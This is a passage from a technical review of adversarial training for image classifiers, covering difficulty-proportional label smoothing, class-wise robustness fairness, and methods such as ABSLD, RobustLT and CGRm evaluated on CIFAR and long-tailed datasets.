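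### Label smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Because the best share of images to prune is hard to find, Lee and colleagues prefer to keep every image and soften its label. They call the method difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS):

1. Train normally for 90 epochs, recording whether the network classifies each natural image correctly.
2. Rescale the error counts to a difficulty s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest.
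3. For the remaining epochs, lower the target probability of the true class to t = 1 − (1 − τ) · s.
4. Divide the remaining 1 − t equally among the other classes.

The parameter τ, which Lee and colleagues call λ, is the hardest image's target for its true class. With ten classes and τ = 0.5, the hardest image has a target of 0.5 for its true class and 0.056 for each other class. An image of difficulty 0.5 has targets of 0.75 and 0.028.

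If image C from the worked examples were the hardest image, its target would be 0.5. In plain adversarial training, the upward push on its true-class logit would fall from 0.90 to 0.40, and would stop once the true-class probability on x̂ reached 0.5. C would still contribute to training, but would put little pressure on the network to memorise it.

Lee and colleagues present a theorem that the best target for an image is proportional to the strength of its robust feature. The proof supports softer labels for hard images, but not that exact rule. The objective in the proof is linear in the targets, which may range from 0.5 to 1, so the optimum would normally put each target at one end of the range.

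The experiments give better support. The table shows accuracy under the A³ attack for plain adversarial training and TRADES on a WideResNet-28-10. Pruning removed the hardest 10% of images, and uniform smoothing used roughly the same average target as DPLS.

| Dataset and method | No change | Pruning | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
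| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08 | 54.64 | 54.02 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05 | 29.01 | 27.83 | 29.68 |
| SVHN, plain | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46 | 47.79 | 46.37 | 49.05 |

On CIFAR-10, DPLS raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points over plain adversarial training and left natural accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.13%. Uniform smoothing added only 0.2 points, so most of the benefit came from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. Hard classes gained 3.5 points and easy classes 1.0, so the method did not raise the average by doing worse on hard classes.

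The SVHN result for plain training should be treated with caution because DPLS scored 76.5% under PGD but only 42.0% under A³, a gap that Lee and colleagues acknowledge resembles gradient masking. They saw no such problem on the other datasets.

DPLS also improved MART from 52.2% to 53.2% on CIFAR-10, which was still below TRADES without smoothing. The gain fell to 0.65 points when the difficulty scores came from the MART network itself instead of a TRADES network. Lee and colleagues suspect that MART's weighting distorts the error counts.

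Lowering the weight of hard images helped less than softening their labels. With plain adversarial training, weights that decreased with difficulty gave 53.2% accuracy under A³ and 86.1% natural accuracy, both lower than with DPLS. When Lee and colleagues applied a cruder reweighting method, which Liu and colleagues had designed for one-step training and fine-tuning, natural accuracy collapsed to 25.9%.

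### Whether these results contradict MART

Wang and colleagues based MART on experiments in which leaving misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images increased robust accuracy. Both results can be true because an unperturbed image, unlike a removed one, still trains the network to fit its label.

Lee and colleagues' simplified model illustrates the difference, though they did not apply it to this case. If training attacks the normal examples but leaves the hard ones unperturbed, a non-robust feature gets a positive weight when its mean, βη, exceeds ε times the fraction of examples attacked, m/(m + n). With 13% of the images unperturbed, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, features with means between 0.87ε and ε would get positive weights. Adversarial training would ignore these features if it attacked every image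 or if the hard images were removed.

A third option, used by Altinisik and colleagues, is to move misclassified images towards the decision boundary instead of leaving them alone or removing them. On a WideResNet-34-10, they measured 89.0% natural accuracy and 54.6% accuracy under PGD-20, against 84.2% and 56.3% for MART with ordinary cross-entropy. Making hard images easier thus raised natural accuracy but lowered robustness somewhat. Under AutoAttack, their method scored 52.1%. They list 55.7% for a released MART network, which is well above other retests of MART without extra data.

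The studies also define difficult images differently. Wang and colleagues took the 13% of training images that a fully trained network still misclassified, and MART's weight depends on the current true-class probability. Lee and colleagues count errors over many epochs. If the network misclassified an image for 60 epochs and then learned it, DPLS would still treat it as fairly hard, with a target of about 0.67, while MART might by then give it a weight near zero. But images the network never learns are hard by either definition. The groups are also similar in size, since 13% lies within the range where pruning helped. Differences in selection are therefore unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

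A more important difference is that MART's example weight applies only to the KL term, which pulls against the label on a misclassified image, whereas memorisation means fitting the label. For image C, the MART loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of 0.41, not far from the 0.5 that DPLS would set for the hardest image. Temporal ensembling is even closer to MART in form, because it also combines adversarial cross-entropy with a pull towards the network's natural outputs.

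The evidence on memorisation is therefore stronger against GAIRAT and MAIL, which give hard images extra weight in the cross-entropy itself. MART still applies boosted cross-entropy to every image at full weight, and its KL term may not offset this enough on the hardest images. The extra point of robust accuracy that DPLS added to MART is consistent with this explanation.

A conflict remains over the KL term. Ge and colleagues reduced it on hard images, and so did Lee and colleagues when they combined DPLS with TRADES. But the term has a different role in TRADES than in MART. TRADES computes cross-entropy only on the natural image, so a smaller KL penalty means less adversarial training on that image. MART's boosted cross-entropy already trains on x̂, so a smaller penalty leaves the network freer to fit the label under attack. Results on KL weights in TRADES may therefore not carry over to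 MART.

None of these studies directly tested whether the hardest examples should count less by replacing MART's weight 1 − p_y(x) with p_y(x) while keeping boosted cross-entropy. Such a comparison would need to tune λ separately for each version and evaluate both with AutoAttack.

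## 2021–2026: weights for whole classes

Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks on some classes far better than on others. The methods described so far address this only by weighting individual images. Other methods estimate the risk for each class and treat all images in that class alike.

### Strong and weak classes

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the CIFAR-10 classes after ordinary and adversarial training of a PreActResNet-18. The table gives percentages for the two hardest and two easiest classes, with robust accuracy measured under PGD at ε = 8/255.

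| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy, ordinary training | 88.7 | 90.0 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Natural accuracy, adversarial training | 65.2 | 73.1 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 17.3 | 33.6 | 65.7 | 59.2 |

The network's average robust accuracy of 43.6% is not representative of its robust accuracy on either cats or cars. Adversarial training also reduced natural accuracy by 23.5 points on cats but only 4.3 on cars, although CIFAR-10 has the same number of images of each.

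Xu and colleagues explain the gap with two normally distributed classes, the hard one more spread out than the easy one. Suppose each input is a single number, the hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at −0.34 and misclassifies 12% of the hard class and 5% of the easy one. An attack that can shift every input by 0.5 brings the classes closer together, and the best boundary under attack is −0.08, further into the hard class. On natural inputs, this new boundary misclassifies 15% of the hard class and 3% of the easy one.

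The same classes are weak in many networks. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks by a lower bound on the Euclidean size of an alteration that fools the network. Cats had the lowest score in 13 networks and dogs in the other four. Shah and colleagues also found that networks with higher average scores had larger gaps between their best and worst classes. However, the five networks with the highest average scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients, which measure inequality relative to the average. Greater robustness therefore does not clearly make classes more unequal.

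Rare classes do even worse. CIFAR10-LT is a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of the most common class, 100 of the rarest, and the same number of test images for every class. Zhao, Min and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on it with plain adversarial training in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026). Accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.9% overall but 15.5% on the eight rarest classes, which implies about 83% on the two most common.

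### The first class weights

Most early remedies minimise a weighted sum of the classes' risks, a form that *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) sets out:

w_1 · R_1 + … + w_K · R_K

R_k is the average robust risk of class k and w_k is its weight. On balanced data, equal weights give plain adversarial training. Worst-class methods put more weight on the currently weakest class.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) raised the weight of any class whose accuracy was below the mean and lowered the weight of any class above it. Under adversarial training, this shrank the gap between the worst class and the mean from about 30 points to about 10, while natural accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%.

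Xu and colleagues split each class's robust risk into natural and boundary risk, as TRADES does, and limited how far either could exceed the average across classes. Giving the worst class extra weight did not by itself fix its boundary risk, but training it against larger perturbations did.

*WAT* (2023) shows how sensitive robust accuracy is to the class weights. Raising one class's weight in TRADES from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by only 0.09%. Raising it again to 0.25 lowered both. With ten classes and weights that add up to one, an equal share is 0.10, so part of the first gain came from correcting a weight that started below an equal share.

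Researchers also disagree about which classes need the stronger penalty. CFA, a 2023 method, gives a larger attack and a larger trade-off parameter to classes that are already robust, while Zhao, Min and colleagues give the larger trade-off parameter to weak ones. ARoW, which has no class weights, also narrowed the gap between classes.

### Pooling images into one estimate

MART's weight depends on the network's output on a single image, whereas a class estimate averages over many images, so one mislabelled image hardly affects it. If a class's robust accuracy is 20%, the estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points with 500 images and 12.6 points with ten. The estimates are therefore least stable for the rare classes that most need improvement.

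The same problem affects tests. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a worst-class accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, three times that of the overall average. Small differences in worst-class accuracy are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Pooling also hides differences within a class. If the worked examples A and C were both cats, a class weight would treat them identically, whereas MART gives their KL terms weights of 0.05 and 0.80. A class weight raises the pressure to fit every cat, including the hardest ones. Lee and colleagues' label smoothing instead lowers that pressure image by image.

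### Anti-bias soft label distillation

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, change the target for each class instead of its weight. Their method, ABSLD, builds on RSLAD, which trains a small student network to match a larger robust teacher's output on the natural image x when the student is given either x or x̂.

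ABSLD divides the teacher's logits by a temperature before applying the softmax. If the teacher's output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a temperature of 0.5 sharpens it to (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), and a temperature of 5 flattens it to (0.41, 0.32, 0.28). These are the limits that ABSLD uses in most experiments. After each epoch, it updates the temperature τ_k of class k:

τ_k ← τ_k − η · (R_k − R_mean) / max_j |R_j − R_mean|

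R_k is the student's cross-entropy on adversarial examples of class k, and η starts at 0.1. Classes with above-average risk get sharper targets and the others get softer ones. A second set of temperatures, based on natural risk, applies to the natural images.

A class weight scales the push towards a target, while a temperature changes the target. Suppose the student gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.7. The upward push on the student's true-class logit is the difference, 0.2. Doubling the class weight raises the push to 0.4, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises it to 0.41. Once the student reaches 0.7, however, the weighted push is zero, while the sharper target still gives a push of 0.21.

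The closest reweighting method for comparison is Fair-RSLAD, which starts from the same method but gives more weight to classes on which fewer PGD steps are enough to fool the network. The table shows results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD, all classes alike | 51.25 | 25.5 |
| Fair-RSLAD, class weights | 50.69 | 25.4 |
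| ABSLD, class temperatures | 50.25 | 31.0 |
| ABSLD with class weights | 49.96 | 31.8 |
| ABSLD with class weights and attack sizes | 49.17 | 35.0 |

Temperatures raised worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by one point. Fair-RSLAD's weights lowered average accuracy without improving worst-class accuracy, but Fair-RSLAD measures risk differently, so its weak result may not apply to all class weights. Adding weights to ABSLD based on its own risk measure raised worst-class accuracy by 0.8 points, which is within sampling error. Changing the attack sizes as well raised worst-class accuracy by another 3.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.8.

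On CIFAR-100, ABSLD raised accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from 3.7% to 5.6% but lowered average accuracy from 26.5% to 25.4%. Fair-RSLAD scored 3.9% on the worst tenth and 26.2% on average.

Even without a teacher, adjusting label smoothing by class raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 18.0% to 25.7%, while average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.1%. Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute ABSLD's advantage over weights partly to less overfitting, because the gap between its training and test risk was smaller. For every method, they kept the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness. Since worst-class accuracy fluctuates during training, this choice probably inflates all the worst-class figures somewhat.

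### Larger attacks for rare classes

In long-tailed data, a class can be weak because the network has seen few examples of it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, compensate by changing the size of the training attack, which alters the adversarial examples themselves rather than their weight in the loss. They argue that a network biased towards common classes produces biased adversarial examples, which reinforce the bias.

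A simple example shows how this moves the decision boundary. Suppose two classes have means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first is twice as common. If the attack can shift every input by 0.2, the best boundary lies at −0.19, too close to the rare class. Increasing the attack size for the rare class to 0.64 pushes its training examples further towards the common class and returns the best boundary to zero. Doubling the rare class's loss weight would have the same effect here, so experiments would have to show that adjusting attack sizes works better than adjusting weights.

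The method, RobustLT, sets the attack size for class y as follows:

ε_y = (1 − α) · ε + α · ε · √(log K_y) / M

K_y is the size of the most common class divided by the size of class y. M is the average of √(log K_y) over all training images, so the average attack size stays at ε. With α = 0.3, the setting for CIFAR10-LT, the most common class has an attack size of 5.6/255 and the rarest has 12.9/255. Attacks start at zero and reach these sizes after 80% of training, which keeps the adversarial examples from changing too abruptly between epochs.

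Zhang, Guo and colleagues added RobustLT to six training methods. On CIFAR10-LT, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.1 to 2.9 points with all six. Too large an α reduced robustness, and the benefit was smaller on ResNet-18 than on a WideResNet. They acknowledge that the square-root formula depends on a simplified model with linear classifiers and normally distributed data. They conclude more generally that rarer classes need larger attacks.

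### Confusion-geometry rebalancing

Class size is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a rare class may be easy to recognise. Zhao, Min and colleagues keep RobustLT's attack sizes but set the loss weights from measured errors. Every ten epochs, their method, CGRm, runs this feedback loop:

1. Attack a monitoring subset of the training images and measure each class's robust accuracy a_c.
2. Compute the shortfall from the mean across classes, g_c = max(a_mean − a_c, 0).
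3. Compute the leaving rate e_c, the share of the class's attacked images that the network assigns to another class.
4. Add g_c and e_c, then divide by the average of this sum over all classes. The result is the class's score.
5. Smooth the score with a moving average to get s_c. All scores start at 1.
6. Set the class's loss weight to w_c = (1 + s_c)/2 and its trade-off parameter to λ_c = λ · (1 + s_c)/2, with upper limits on both adjustments.

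The formulas in the last step are simplified, using the fact that the scores always average one. When the base method is TRADES, the penalty on an image of class c is:

w_c · λ_c · KL(p(x)‖p(x̂))

Suppose three classes have robust accuracies of 60%, 40% and 20%, so the mean is 40%. The weakest class has a shortfall of 0.20 and a leaving rate of 0.80, which add up to 1.00. The sums for the other two classes are 0.40 and 0.60, so the average sum is 0.67. Dividing 1.00 by this average gives the weakest class a score of 1.5. If the moving average gives equal weight to the old score of 1 and the new one, s_c is 1.25. The loss weight becomes 1.125 and, with λ = 6, the trade-off parameter becomes 6.75. Their product multiplies the KL term by 7.6 instead of 6. If the measurements stayed the same, this multiplier would approach 9.4.

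The loop's two measurements, a class's leaving rate and its robust accuracy, give the same information because the first is one minus the second. The loss weight and the trade-off parameter also adjust the KL term by the same factor unless one reaches its limit. This fits the ablation on CIFAR10-LT, where removing either had almost the same effect. In both cases, accuracy on the eight rarer classes under PGD-20 fell from 27.1% to 25.0%.

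CGRm also corrects the natural cross-entropy for class frequency by adding the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's logit during training. It then penalises small logit margins between pairs of classes that the network often confuses under attack, especially when the wrong class is common and has similar internal features. For example, if the network mostly mistakes attacked images of cats for dogs, the penalty pushes the cat logit above the dog logit.

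Accuracy on the rarer classes was 20.5% without the frequency correction, and 22.3% with the correction but without the feedback or the margin penalty. Removing only the margin penalty gave 24.6%, although the average over all classes rose from 34.9% to 35.4%. These figures are for PGD-20, not AutoAttack.

### What the common classes lose

Zhao, Min and colleagues also tested WideResNet-28-10 networks with AutoAttack. The table shows their CIFAR10-LT results in percent. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the test set has the same number of images in each class. AWP stands for adversarial weight perturbation.

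| Training method | All classes | Eight rarer classes | Two most common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 28.9 | 15.5 | 83 |
| with RobustLT | 30.0 | 17.8 | 79 |
| with CGRm | 33.0 | 25.1 | 65 |
| TRADES | 30.8 | 17.3 | 85 |
| with RobustLT | 31.2 | 18.4 | 82 |
| with CGRm | 32.2 | 22.7 | 71 |
| AWP | 29.2 | 14.8 | 87 |
| with RobustLT | 35.0 | 24.7 | 76 |
| with CGRm | 37.4 | 30.6 | 65 |

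CGRm raised accuracy on the rarer classes by 5 to 16 points and lowered it on the two most common by 14 to 22. The average rose because eight classes gained and two lost. Common classes may also make up most of the inputs in deployment, in which case overall accuracy could fall. But an attacker who can choose the class would target the weakest one, where CGRm's networks are clearly safer.

CGRm's best average is no higher than the 37.5% that Zhang, Guo and colleagues reported for RobustLT combined with AT-BSL, a method with a similar frequency correction and extra data augmentation. The networks in the two papers were trained separately, so these results can't show which method is better, but they suggest that augmentation may matter as much as the feedback loop.

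The gains were smaller with more classes and milder imbalance. On CIFAR100-LT, where the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest, adding CGRm to plain adversarial training raised accuracy on the 80 rarest classes from 15.5% to 17.0%. Average accuracy over all classes fell from 17.4% to 17.3%, which implies a loss of about seven points on the 20 most common classes.
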